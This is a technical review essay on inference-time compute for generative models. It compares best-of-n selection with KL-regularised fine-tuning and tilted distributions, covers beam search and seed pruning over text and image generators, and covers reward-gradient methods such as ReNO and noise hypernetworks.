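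Best-of-n is in fact a tilted distribution itself, for a different reward. Since $F^{n-1}$ equals $e^{(n-1)\ln F}$, best-of-n is the exact optimum of KL-penalised training when the reward is the logarithm of the rank and $\lambda$ is $1/(n-1)$. This is presumably what the published abstract of Gui and colleagues has in mind when it describes best-of-n as essentially RLHF with a transformed reward. With the original reward, the match is exact only in special cases. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that if no two outputs tie, the two distributions coincide only when the rank grows exponentially with the reward up to a highest possible score. No finite list of outputs can satisfy this, though a continuous latent could. In one discrete version of their example, with $d$ equally likely outputs, the gap shrinks roughly as $1/(8d^2)$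 once $n$ is fairly large. (A pass/fail reward, where nearly everything ties, is an easy case. For any single prompt, best-of-n is then exactly a tilted distribution, although the $\lambda$ that matches it differs between prompts.)

Using the rank instead of the reward loses almost nothing if the goal is to win comparisons against the base model. Gui and colleagues derive the distribution with the highest win rate at each KL divergence, which multiplies the base density by $e^{cF(x)}$ for some constant $c$. At the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, their formulas give a maximum of 80.4%, and best-of-4 wins 80%. At the divergence of best-of-16, the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point. No training method, for text or images, could therefore win noticeably more often at the same KL divergence from the base model.

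They also trained a language model to imitate best-of-8. For a similar change in answer length, it beat the base model on a set of dialogues much more often than models trained with other methods did. At least for text, then, training that targets the best-of-n distribution can get close to it, and the user no longer has to generate eight answers to each prompt.

Average reward is a harder test than win rate, because one very high score can count for more than many small wins. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become equivalent as outputs get longer, with the gap per token going to zero. The proof assumes that answers are made of independent tokens whose rewards add up, and that the number of draws grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the independence assumption by letting each token depend on the ones just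 before it, but they still assume that the reward is a sum of local pieces. The reward for a picture of "a green laptop left of a pink pizza" does not obviously split like that, and a denoised latent is not a growing sequence.

The numerical checks are probably better evidence for images than these theorems are. Yang and colleagues generated random base models and rewards, and compared best-of-n with the tilted distribution at the same KL budget. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats for any $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. This is encouraging because there are vastly more than 1,000 possible images, though the match may be closer for random rewards than for real ones. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar approximation in a different way. Under what the paper calls strong assumptions,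 best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution whose $\lambda$ shrinks slowly as $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$.

Mroueh proves a bound on the gap for finite $n$ without any assumption about tokens, so it could apply to images, but it is too loose to support the argument. For $n=4$ the bound is at least about 2.6 nats, whatever the reward, while best-of-4 is itself only 0.64 nats from the base model.

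Best-of-n has a nearly optimal trade-off between win rate and KL divergence from the base model, but it can take more draws than another method to reach the same win rate. Beirami and colleagues compare it with drawing until an output reaches a chosen threshold. If one output in four reaches the threshold, this method takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons with the base model, against 80% for best-of-4. But it also moves 1.39 nats from the base model, and at about that distance best-of-10 wins 91%. A service that pays for every picture it generates may well prefer the threshold method despite its worse KL trade-off.

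### One framework for text and diffusion

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) make the most direct case for transfer in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*. They study a soft version of best-of-n, in which the selector picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$ instead of always taking the top one. As $n$ grows, the output converges to the tilted distribution with the true reward, not one based on ranks. The proof mostly uses the law of large numbers. The selector divides each candidate's weight by the total weight of all candidates, and for large $n$ that total is approximately $n$ times the constant $Z$.

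The paper proves this for language models and omits the proof for diffusion models because the same steps apply. Its image example scores each picture by the probability that a classifier would assign the prompt to it. As the number of draws grows, soft selection on this score converges to the distribution that guidance is meant to produce, in which pictures match the prompt more closely than in the training data. The paper notes that ordinary guidance does not in general reach that distribution.

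If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R$, the number of candidates that the proof requires grows like $e^{2R/\lambda}$. In the example with $\lambda=0.28$ and a reward of at most 1, that is about 1,300, before a further logarithmic factor. Fewer candidates may be enough in practice.

The same note warns that training diffusion models requires a stand-in for the KL term, and that the one Jiao and colleagues discuss may be inaccurate. The parallel with text is exact for the training target but only approximate for the usual method of training toward it.

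### What this predicts for image generators

If the theory is a good guide, an experiment on one image generator, with one reward for both methods, should show several things.

On the reward that both methods use, best-of-n should score almost as high as any fine-tuned model at the same distance from the base model. A fine-tuned model could still score higher by moving further from the base model.

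With a pass/fail reward and a perfect selector, the best of a limited number of base-model pictures should match one picture from the fine-tuned model. As prompts get harder, the number needed should approach the factor by which training raised the odds of passing.

If the fine-tuned model often produces some kind of image, the base model should sometimes produce it too, because neither the best-of-n formula nor the RLHF formula can give weight to an output that had none before. A diffusion model probably gives almost every latent some tiny density, so in practice the limit is how many samples someone is willing to generate. Still, if training made a hopeless prompt easy but left moderately hard prompts about as hard as before, no single reweighting of the base model's outputs by the reward could explain it.

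The argument from ranks that Khalaf and colleagues made for text also holds for images. If the selector makes mistakes among its highest scores, images should therefore get worse beyond some $n$, as text answers did.

Some of the agreement between text and image results would be very weak evidence, though, because the formulas hold for any reward, including a useless one. If the selector gave each picture an arbitrary score computed from its pixels, best-of-64 would still beat the base model 98% of the time on that score and move 3.17 nats from it, but people would notice no improvement in the pictures. The theory shows how efficiently a method raises a given reward, not whether the reward measures anything people want. Image rewards may be better or worse than text rewards at measuring that.

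The other weakness is that training may not reach the tilted distribution, which is an optimum. A real training run may stop early, get stuck or settle somewhere else, whereas the formula for best-of-n describes what happens when somebody draws $n$ pictures and keeps the best. PPO and GRPO fell well short of the optimum in the language-model experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and nothing in the theory suggests that the image versions of these algorithms get any closer. A generator that falls short in this way would make best-of-n look better than the theory predicts.

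## The case that search needs tokens

Best-of-n scores only finished outputs, so it works the same way whether a generator draws tokens or removes noise. Researchers who work on text can also use compute more selectively, by scoring partial answers, dropping the bad ones and continuing the good ones. If image generators cannot do this, results about text will overstate how much extra compute at generation time can improve images. One group of researchers argues that image generators need tokens to search this way.

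### What search uses in a language model

The result that people usually want to apply to image generation comes from *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The paper used a version of Google's language model PaLM 2 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

Their selector scores every step of a solution. To train it, they had the model finish partial solutions many times and recorded how often the results were correct, so the score of a partial solution estimates the chance that the model will finish it correctly.

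Beam search uses these scores while the model is writing. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 different first steps and the selector keeps the best 4. The model then writes 4 different second steps for each of those, again making 16, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n with small budgets but often fell behind with large ones, because its effect depended on how hard the questions were. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, more beam search made the answers worse, apparently because it exploited the selector's mistakes. Some solutions ended in empty, repetitive steps, and others shrank to one or two steps. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n on the third and fourth levels, and nothing helped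 much on the hardest. By choosing the best method for each level, the team nearly matched best-of-64 with the compute of 16 answers, not counting the compute needed to find out how hard each question is.

They also compared the small model, given extra compute per question, with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total compute for training and use equal. The small model did better on easier questions, and on some harder ones when answering used little compute compared with training. The larger model did better on the hardest questions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported a more extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems. The best strategy again depended on the model, the step-level selector and the difficulty of the question.

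Beam search relies on three properties of text. A partial answer is readable, since the first lines of a half-written solution remain in the finished one. Branching requires nothing extra, because the model draws each token at random and can continue the same beginning in several ways. And the model computes a beginning only once for all the continuations that share it.

Snell and colleagues' version of best-of-n adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Two images hardly ever match the way two final answers can, so this method has no obvious counterpart for images.

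A diffusion model looks much worse suited to search. Halfway through sampling, its latent is still full of noise, and a deterministic sampler has only one way to continue from there. Every denoising step also rewrites the whole latent, so no part of the image is finished before the rest.

### Searching over noise

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tried search anyway, on FLUX.1-dev, a flow model with 12 billion parameters. Giving one picture more denoising steps stops helping after a few dozen, so they spent the compute on looking for better noise, in three ways:

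- Random search draws independent starting noises and keeps the best picture. This is best-of-n.
- Zero-order search begins with one starting noise, tries a few others close to it, moves to the best of them and repeats.
- Search over paths denoises several latents partway, adds different doses of fresh noise to each, denoises them slightly further than before, keeps the best and repeats.

None of these methods uses the reward gradient. Each had 2,880 function evaluations per prompt, enough for random search to generate 96 pictures at 30 steps each. The prompts came from DrawBench, a varied set of 200. With ImageReward as the selector, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.97 to 1.58 with random search, 1.50 with zero-order search and 1.49 with search over paths.

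A separate judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, also gave random search the highest score with each of the four selectors tested. The margins were small, for example 87.1 points out of 100 against 86.2 and 86.3. This result makes it less likely that random search won simply because it was best at exploiting ImageReward, which had been both selector and judge.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the other two methods being local. Those methods use their budget to improve a starting point that may be poor, while random search can land anywhere. On FLUX, the team tested only small versions of both local methods, with two neighbours or two initial noises, so a better-tuned local search may do better.

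### Beam search over picture tokens

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, took the FLUX result as a sign that continuous latents don't suit search. They used Infinity, a 2-billion-parameter model that builds a picture from tokens at 13 scales, from coarse to fine. The network generates all the tokens of a scale in one pass. Their main beam search keeps three partial pictures and tries five continuations of each at every scale, for 195 pictures in all.

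This raised Infinity's average ImageReward score on DrawBench from 0.94 to 1.59. A search with 390 pictures reached 1.68, above the 1.58 that Ma and colleagues got from the much larger FLUX. On GenEval, beam search raised the score from 0.67 to 0.83. Riise and colleagues conclude that tokens are responsible, because they let the search prune early and reuse shared beginnings.

The reuse is real, but it doesn't depend on tokens. Beam search needed 1,365 evaluations for its 195 pictures, and random search with the same model needed 2,535. (The paper's introduction attaches the resulting saving of 46% to the comparison with FLUX. The FLUX searches actually used 2,880 evaluations for 96 pictures, or 1,920 for 64.) The smaller number follows from the shape of the search. Riise and colleagues complete every candidate before they score it, so the 15 candidates at the first scale take 13 passes each,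 the 15 at the second scale take 12, and the 15 at the last scale take one:

$$15 \times (13 + 12 + \dots + 1) = 15 \times 91 = 1{,}365$$

If a diffusion sampler with 13 steps stored its latents and branched at every step, it would need exactly as many. It would also store less, since each new latent depends only on the one before it.

Counting passes also overstates how much computation beam search saves. All 195 candidates go through the last scale with either search, and the largest reduction is at the first scale, which runs 15 times instead of 195. In *TTS-VAR*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) measured the memory and compute used at each scale in the same model and found that the early scales use very little compared with the late ones. Beam search therefore mostly saves passes that take little compute, and the saving in computation must be well below 46%.

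The gap in quality between the two searches is modest. Random search with 195 pictures scored 1.48, a gain of 0.54 compared with beam search's 0.65. Beam search is still worth having, since doubling random search to 390 pictures raised its score only to 1.52. But ImageReward both guided the searches and produced these scores. On CLIPScore, a different measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, both searches scored 0.73. Riise and colleagues report no random search results for GenEval. Chen and colleagues raised Infinity's GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.74 with best-of-8, but nobody has reported a score for best-of-195.

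Another problem with the FLUX comparison is that the two models used different selectors. Riise and colleagues report that Infinity with search scores higher than FLUX with search in every category of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for colours, shapes, positions and counts. Their FLUX scores come from Ma and colleagues, who used a mixture of three selectors, while their Infinity scores come from search with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to check prompts. Both papers also give results with ImageReward alone as the selector, and the comparison looks different in those results.

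| ImageReward as selector | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Count | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, one picture | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| FLUX, random search, 64 pictures | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Infinity, one picture | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Infinity, random search, 195 pictures | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
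| Infinity, beam search, 195 pictures | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

With the same selector, FLUX scores higher on positions and counts. Infinity scores slightly higher on colour and texture and clearly higher on complex prompts, where it also started higher. Riise and colleagues used a newer version of the benchmark, so small differences mean little. Infinity improved more over its own single picture in most categories, but random search accounts for nearly all of that improvement except in position.

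The two models also differ in size, training data and architecture, so even a clear win for Infinity would not show that tokens caused it. Riise and colleagues acknowledge that one pass of FLUX does not take the same amount of compute as one pass of Infinity. This difference probably favours Infinity, because its passes should take much less. Their paper makes a good practical case for searching with a small, fast generator.

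It provides little evidence about scoring partial pictures, because their search only scores finished ones. Chen and colleagues scored partial pictures from Infinity at several scales, dropping weak ones and duplicating strong ones. With eight candidates this reached 0.718 on GenEval, below the 0.736 of plain best-of-8. Scores at the early scales were a poor guide to the finished picture, and a token stays fixed once the model has drawn it, so later scales can't repair a bad start. Grouping the early candidates by layout, keeping one from each group and scoring only at the late scales worked better, reaching 0.753.

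Unlike a denoised latent, a sequence of tokens comes with a probability for every choice. *ScalingAR* (2025) uses these probabilities to gauge how uncertain the model is about its next tokens and prunes partial images on that basis, without decoding them or calling an outside reward model.

### Reading and pruning half-denoised pictures

A half-denoised latent is more readable than it looks. Since $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$ and the flow network predicts $v = x_1 - x_0$ at every step, subtracting $t$ times the prediction gives

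$$x_t - t\,v = x_0$$

so each step already contains a guess at the finished picture, at no extra cost in network passes. Early on the guess is blurry, because the network can only predict an average over the pictures that the latent might still become. The project page for one of the pruning methods shows such previews for the prompt "a photo of a cow left of a stop sign". The coarse layout is mostly settled early, while the latent itself still looks like noise.

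Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, built the simplest possible search on these previews. To spend the compute of four full pictures, they start eight seeds, keep the best four previews after a quarter of the steps, keep two after half of the steps and finish those. The cost in full pictures is

$$\tfrac14 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 4$$

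This search needs no branching, but Feynman-Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses it. It runs several latents side by side with a stochastic sampler. At a few points it redraws the whole group, choosing each latent with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward of its preview. Good latents get duplicated and bad ones disappear, and the sampler's fresh noise makes the duplicates diverge. The aim is to sample from the tilted distribution.

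Guimarães and Perona compared these methods on GenEval's 553 prompts, using ImageReward as the selector and the compute needed to generate four pictures. Three people judged whether each picture fitted its prompt, and the majority decided. Each cell below gives the GenEval score, then the share of pictures that people accepted, both in per cent.

| Generator | One picture | Best-of-4 | Feynman-Kac steering | Seed pruning |
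|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43 / 43 | 54 / 59 | 53 / 57 | 57 / 62 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53 / 53 | 63 / 68 | 63 / 68 | 65 / 71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 71 / 79 | 75 / 83 | 74 / 84 | 75 / 84 |

Pruning helped on the two older diffusion models. On the flow model, pruning led best-of-4 by about six pictures out of 553 in the human ratings, which is probably noise. Feynman-Kac steering did no better than best-of-4 overall.

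A tree search in the same experiment searched harder than best-of-4 and got more reward but produced worse pictures, which is the same kind of failure as beam search on easy maths questions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the ImageReward score to 0.78, against 0.66 for best-of-4, but people accepted only 51% of its pictures.

Seed pruning can never beat drawing all eight pictures in full and choosing the best, so it can help no more than doubling n would. Riise and colleagues found that the expected best score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each doubling adds about the same small amount. Pruning also works only for features that the sampler settles early, and Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for fine detail and general attractiveness.

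*Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how early a selector can tell which picture will be best, by comparing rankings of FLUX previews with rankings of the finished pictures. An ordinary reward model put about 63% of pairs in the right order after 20% of the steps, 76% after 40% and 85% after 60%, where guessing would give 50%. One cause of the errors is that reward models are trained on clean pictures, so when shown blurry previews they give higher scores to simple, cartoonish pictures with strong edges.

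Yu and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to predict the finished picture's score from a preview, much as Snell and colleagues trained a selector to predict the final outcome from a half-written solution. This training raised the figure at 20% of the steps from 63% to about 70%. In Yu and colleagues' search experiments, the best of the older methods had an average ImageReward score of 1.53. Pruning with an ordinary reward model raised this to 1.58, and pruning with the retrained one raised it to 1.82. These scores come from the same reward that guided the search, so they don't show that people would like the pictures more, but they suggest that scoring unfinished work well matters more to search than whether the generator uses tokens.

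Branching is harder to defend, because it requires a flow model to switch to a stochastic sampler. On FLUX, Yu and colleagues found that this sampler gave lower rewards than the deterministic one even with three times as many steps. With the compute of six pictures, best-of-6 reached an ImageReward score of 1.39. Feynman-Kac steering reached 1.34, and every other branching method they tried also scored below best-of-6. So the objection is partly right for current flow models. They can stop a bad picture early, but they gain less from trying several continuations of a good one than from generating more pictures from scratch.

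### Counting the selector's time

All of these comparisons count the generator's passes but not the selector's computation. This omission matters little if the selector is fast. Riise and colleagues measured 25 milliseconds per picture for ImageReward and 500 for their vision-language selector, compared with 800 to generate a picture with Infinity. In Guimarães and Perona's experiment, which used ImageReward, the extra decoding and scoring made seed pruning 5% to 13% slower than best-of-4.

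In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested three generators on three benchmarks, giving every method the same total running time, up to 300 seconds per prompt, with every step counted. Plain best-of-n beat breadth-first, depth-first and zero-order search in all nine combinations of generator and benchmark. On GenEval with FLUX, for example, its score averaged over the time budget was 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the best of the other three. When they counted only generator passes, breadth-first search, which repeatedly scores previews, slightly beat best-of-n on the smallest generator.

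These results need not conflict with those for seed pruning. Rawal and colleagues typically use a vision-language model as the selector, so each extra check takes a lot of compute, and on FLUX they had to switch to a stochastic sampler so that the guided searches could branch. Seed pruning checks only twice before the end and never branches. Checking before the end seems to be worthwhile when the checks are few and need little compute, but not when they are many and need a lot.

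Their method instead uses less compute per candidate. It produces rough drafts by stopping early, skipping some of the network's layers and extrapolating others from previous steps. The selector picks a draft, and the generator finishes only that one at full quality. On the two larger generators, this clearly beat plain best-of-n, for example 0.68 to 0.60 on GenAI-Bench with FLUX. On the smallest, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.66 and 0.65.

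Vision-language selectors had trouble choosing among many drafts. When the selector rated drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and for about 30% of prompts at least 20 drafts shared the top score. Rawal and colleagues broke these ties by having the selector compare the leading drafts in pairs.

Another way to reduce the computation the selector needs is to give it the generator's internal activations instead of having it encode the decoded picture. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, trained a small language model to score a picture from activations partway through the generator, which skips the rest of the network, the decoder and the second encoder. The time to generate and score one candidate fell from 277 to 102 milliseconds. At equal total time, the GenEval score improved by 3.1% in the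 best-of-2 setting, but by only 0.5% for best-of-6. The generator makes a picture in a single step, so there was no partial picture to search over and the gain came purely from faster selection. The selector's training labels came from GenEval's own automatic scoring, so the improvement may be smaller on other measures.

Language models can also use more compute yet finish sooner. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that drawing many answers in parallel used more tokens than writing one long answer but reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

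### Which parts of the language result survive

The claim that a small model with extra compute can match a large one holds for diffusion models, even with only best-of-n. Ma and colleagues ran random search on PixArt-Σ, a much smaller generator than FLUX. With about 9% of the compute that FLUX uses for one picture, PixArt-Σ matched FLUX's ImageReward score of 0.97. Gemini, which was not used in the selection, rated the PixArt-Σ pictures slightly higher, at 85.6 against 84.3. But the small model must already be fairly good. In a test with three sizes of another generator, search could not make up for the weakness of the smallest. A small model can also take longer than a large one to reach the same quality. In Rawal and colleagues' experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter video model, used to make still pictures, needed 300 seconds to reach the level that the 14-billion-parameter version reached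 in 120 to 150.

Scheduling compute within one generation also has a diffusion version. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, consider a sampler that tries $K_t$ different noises at step $t$ and keeps the one with the best preview. They show that the expected gain at that step is approximately

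$$\sigma_t\,a_{K_t}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ measures how strongly the choice of noise at that step affects the final score, and $a_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. The value of $a_K$ grows slowly, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. The best schedule gives each further draw to the step where it adds most. Suppose two steps share eight draws, and one step is three times as sensitive as the other. An equal split gains 4.12 units, while giving six draws to the more sensitive step and two to the other gains 4.37.

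In their experiments, such a schedule did as well as an even one while using 20 to 50% fewer function evaluations. Some of the rewards were simple, such as the average brightness of a picture, so the saving may differ for a reward that checks whether the picture matches the prompt. Adjusting the schedule during sampling is riskier. Cao and colleagues prove that every adaptive rule does badly in some cases, and recommend fixing most of the schedule in advance. Similarly, Riise and colleagues found that shifting candidates to the scales with the most varied scores in Infinity used 40% more evaluations for almost no gain.

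Snell and colleagues' central idea was to spend compute according to the difficulty of the question. These diffusion experiments hardly test it, since they give every prompt the same amount of compute. The idea does not depend on tokens. Suppose that half of the prompts succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, and that a service can generate eight pictures per prompt on average. With a perfect selector, generating eight pictures for every prompt gives a success rate of 78%, while generating two for each easy prompt and fourteen for each hard one gives 88%. A real service would have to estimate the difficulty first, and false passes would again do the most damage on the hard prompts.

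Seed pruning affects the comparison with fine-tuning mainly by reducing the compute that selection needs. An experiment that counts the full compute of every picture in best-of-n may therefore overstate the compute needed for selection by up to a factor of two, compared with Guimarães and Perona's pruning schedule. They also tested versions of their generators that others had fine-tuned directly on the Pick-a-Pic preference pairs, without RL. On GenEval, one picture from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.58. The base model with seed pruning scored 0.65 using the compute of four pictures, and the fine-tuned model with seed pruning scored 0.67. Like best-of-n, pruning can't help when none of the seeds for a prompt leads to a correct picture.

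## The case that gradients change the comparison

A continuous latent can be searched without tokens, and unlike a sequence of tokens, it can also be adjusted using the gradient of the reward. If the reward is a network such as PickScore, this gradient gives the direction in which to change the latent so that the reward rises fastest. The language-model comparisons of best-of-n with RL did not use reward gradients, because PPO and GRPO use only the score of each finished answer. If gradients are much more powerful than scores, we may underestimate from the language results what training can do for an image generator. We may also underestimate what extra compute per picture can do, since a gradient can be used to improve a single picture as well as the model's weights.

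### From the reward back to the noise

Suppose a language model gives "good" a probability of 60% as the next token and "fine" 40%, and the sampler's random number picks "good". A small change in the weights might raise the 60% to 61%, but the sampler still picks "good", so the answer and its reward stay the same. A large enough change makes the sampler pick a different token, and the reward jumps. The slope of the reward is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO avoid the problem by learning from scores alone, but a score does not identify which words to change. Image generators that draw tokens, such as Infinity, have the same problem.

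In a diffusion model with a fixed seed, a slightly different latent gives slightly different pixels, which get a slightly different reward. Every stage is a smooth function, so backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, can run from the reward to the starting noise. It first finds how the reward changes with each pixel, then passes through the decoder to find how it changes with each number in the final latent, and then goes back through the denoising steps. If step $i$ turns latent $x_i$ into $x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the network's prediction and $h_i$ the step size, the gradients at the two latents are related by

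$$g_i = \Big(I - h_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_i}\Big)^{\!\top} g_{i-1}$$

The gradient at the starting noise is the product of all these factors applied to the gradient at the final latent.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, describe two problems with backpropagating the reward through every step. Storing the network's intermediate results for all the steps takes too much memory with current generators. The repeated multiplication can also make the gradient explode or vanish. If each of 40 steps increased the gradient by 20%, it would end up about 1,500 times too large.

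### Training the weights

The first use of the gradient is to fine-tune the generator. Most methods avoid the two problems by following the gradient through only a few steps. ReFL, introduced by Xu and colleagues along with ImageReward, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture in one pass through the network, and backpropagates through that pass. DRaFT and AlignProp, two other early methods, backpropagate through the sampling process itself, and a variant of DRaFT uses only the last step.

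The drawback of ReFL's shortcut is that the reward model scores a blurry guess. Wang, Niu and colleagues instead run the whole sampler without tracking gradients and store every latent and prediction. They then recompute a few of the predictions with gradients on and treat the rest as constants. The finished latent is the starting noise minus the sum of all the $h_i v_i$, so the reward model scores the finished image. Memory grows only with the number of recomputed steps. In the simplest version, each recomputed step adds its own term to the gradient, so there is no product of factors that could explode.

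They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2.1, another network that predicts human preferences, for 250 updates with a batch size of 64. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.288 to 0.400 with their best variant and to 0.387 with ReFL, the 2023 shortcut, so ReFL achieved almost nine tenths of the gain. The average ImageReward score, which was not used in training, rose from 0.95 to 1.45 with their best variant and to 1.38 with ReFL. These gains took few updates, but the paper compares its variants only with other gradient methods, not with policy-gradient RL or best-of-n.

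A trained model is also tied to one reward. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that developers have to repeat the training for every new generator, reward or version.

### Steering each denoising step

The second use leaves the weights alone and nudges the latent during sampling. To draw from the tilted distribution, the sampler would need to add this direction at every noise level:

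$$\nabla_{x_t} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\lambda} \,\big|\, x_t\big]$$

The expectation is over all the finished latents $x_0$ that the noisy latent $x_t$ might still become. Nobody can compute it exactly, so guidance methods replace it with the reward of a single guess, $\hat{x}_0$, which the network supplies at each step anyway:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big)$$

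Early in sampling, the guess can be a poor substitute for the finished image. If a latent could still become a dog on the left or a dog on the right, the guess is a faint mixture of the two, and its reward may have little to do with the reward of either picture. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) found in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* that guidance of this kind stays close to the base model but doesn't raise the reward much, which they attribute to the inaccurate guesses.

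### Optimising the starting noise

The third use is to improve the starting noise. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) generates a picture, scores it, backpropagates from the score to the noise, and adjusts the noise slightly to raise the score, repeating this for 50 rounds. The gradient-free noise searches use only the reward's value, but *ReNO* also uses its gradient in each round.

ReNO avoids exploding gradients by using existing generators that have been distilled, or compressed, to draw a picture in a single step. An earlier method, DOODL, optimised the noise of a 50-step Stable Diffusion model and needed 20 minutes and 40 GB of graphics memory per picture. Using the same CLIPScore reward with a one-step generator, ReNO needed 10 seconds and 10 GB, and raised the score four times as much.

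The reward in the main experiments is a weighted sum of scores from four networks: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore. Another term keeps the length of the noise vector typical of random noise. ReNO returns the highest-scoring picture from all the rounds, so it is partly a best-of-50 in which each candidate improves on the one before. Paid online raters preferred the ReNO version of SD-Turbo, a small one-step generator, to the original 77% of the time.

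### A worked illustration

An idealised example shows how much a gradient can help. Suppose the latent $z$ consists of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the reward is linear, $r = a \cdot z$, where $a$ is a unit vector. Over random latents, the reward then also follows a standard normal distribution. No real image reward is this simple, but here we can calculate everything.

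The tilted distribution reweights the density $e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$ by $e^{a\cdot z/\lambda}$. Completing the square shows that the result is the same bell curve moved by $\delta = 1/\lambda$ along $a$. The average reward rises by $\delta$, and the KL divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so the best possible gain at a given divergence is

$$\text{gain} = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the original distribution, and the optimal shift with the same divergence raises the mean by 1.92 standard deviations. Best-of-16 therefore achieves 92% of the largest gain possible at that divergence.

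Only about one random latent in 3.5 million has a reward at least 5 standard deviations above the mean. The gradient of the reward is $a$ everywhere, so five steps of length 1 along it raise any latent's reward by 5.

| | Gain | KL (nats) | Best possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| Best-of-3.5 million | 5.1 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Five gradient steps | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |

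Even with millions of draws, selection achieves nearly the highest reward possible for its KL divergence from the base model, measured in nats. Using the gradient reduces the compute needed from generating millions of pictures to taking a handful of steps. This fits the theory of the tilted distribution, which limits the reward at a given divergence but not how quickly a method can reach it.

The example also suggests a weakness in checking only the length of the noise, as ReNO does. A noise vector of 10,000 random numbers has a length of about 100. Shifting it by 5 along $a$ raises the typical length to about 100.1. That increase is well within the ordinary variation between random draws, even though the shifted distribution is 12.5 nats from the original.

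### Gradients against best-of-n on one generator

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison in *Noise Hypernetworks*. They ran best-of-50 and 50 rounds of ReNO on the same two generators, with the same mixture of rewards, and measured the results with GenEval. They also trained a small add-on network, the noise hypernetwork, to predict a better starting noise in one pass. It learns from the reward gradient, with a penalty of half the squared change in the noise, which is the KL divergence from the example above. Sampling with this network takes little more time than usual.

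| Method | SD-Turbo | Seconds | SANA-Sprint | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| One picture, noise hypernetwork | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.79 | 15 |
| ReNO, 50 rounds | 0.63 | 20 | 0.81 | 30 |

ReNO with 50 rounds scores two or three points higher on GenEval than best-of-50. But each round takes twice as long as generating and scoring a picture, because of the backward pass, so a fair comparison by time would use best-of-100, which nobody reports. If the GenEval gain grew like the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, best-of-100 would score about 0.61 on SD-Turbo and 0.80 on SANA-Sprint. ReNO would still be ahead, but with only 553 prompts in the benchmark, chance could explain the difference.

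That is a much smaller advantage than in the linear example. One reason is that real rewards are not linear, so the best direction keeps changing and 50 small rounds do not move the noise very far. Another is that the gradient came from the four preference networks, not GenEval, and a higher score from them helps on GenEval only as far as the two agree. For instance, SD-Turbo placed objects correctly in 7% of pictures without either method, 10% with best-of-50 and 11% with ReNO. The 2024 ReNO paper suggested that reward models' limited ability to judge compositions was holding back its results.

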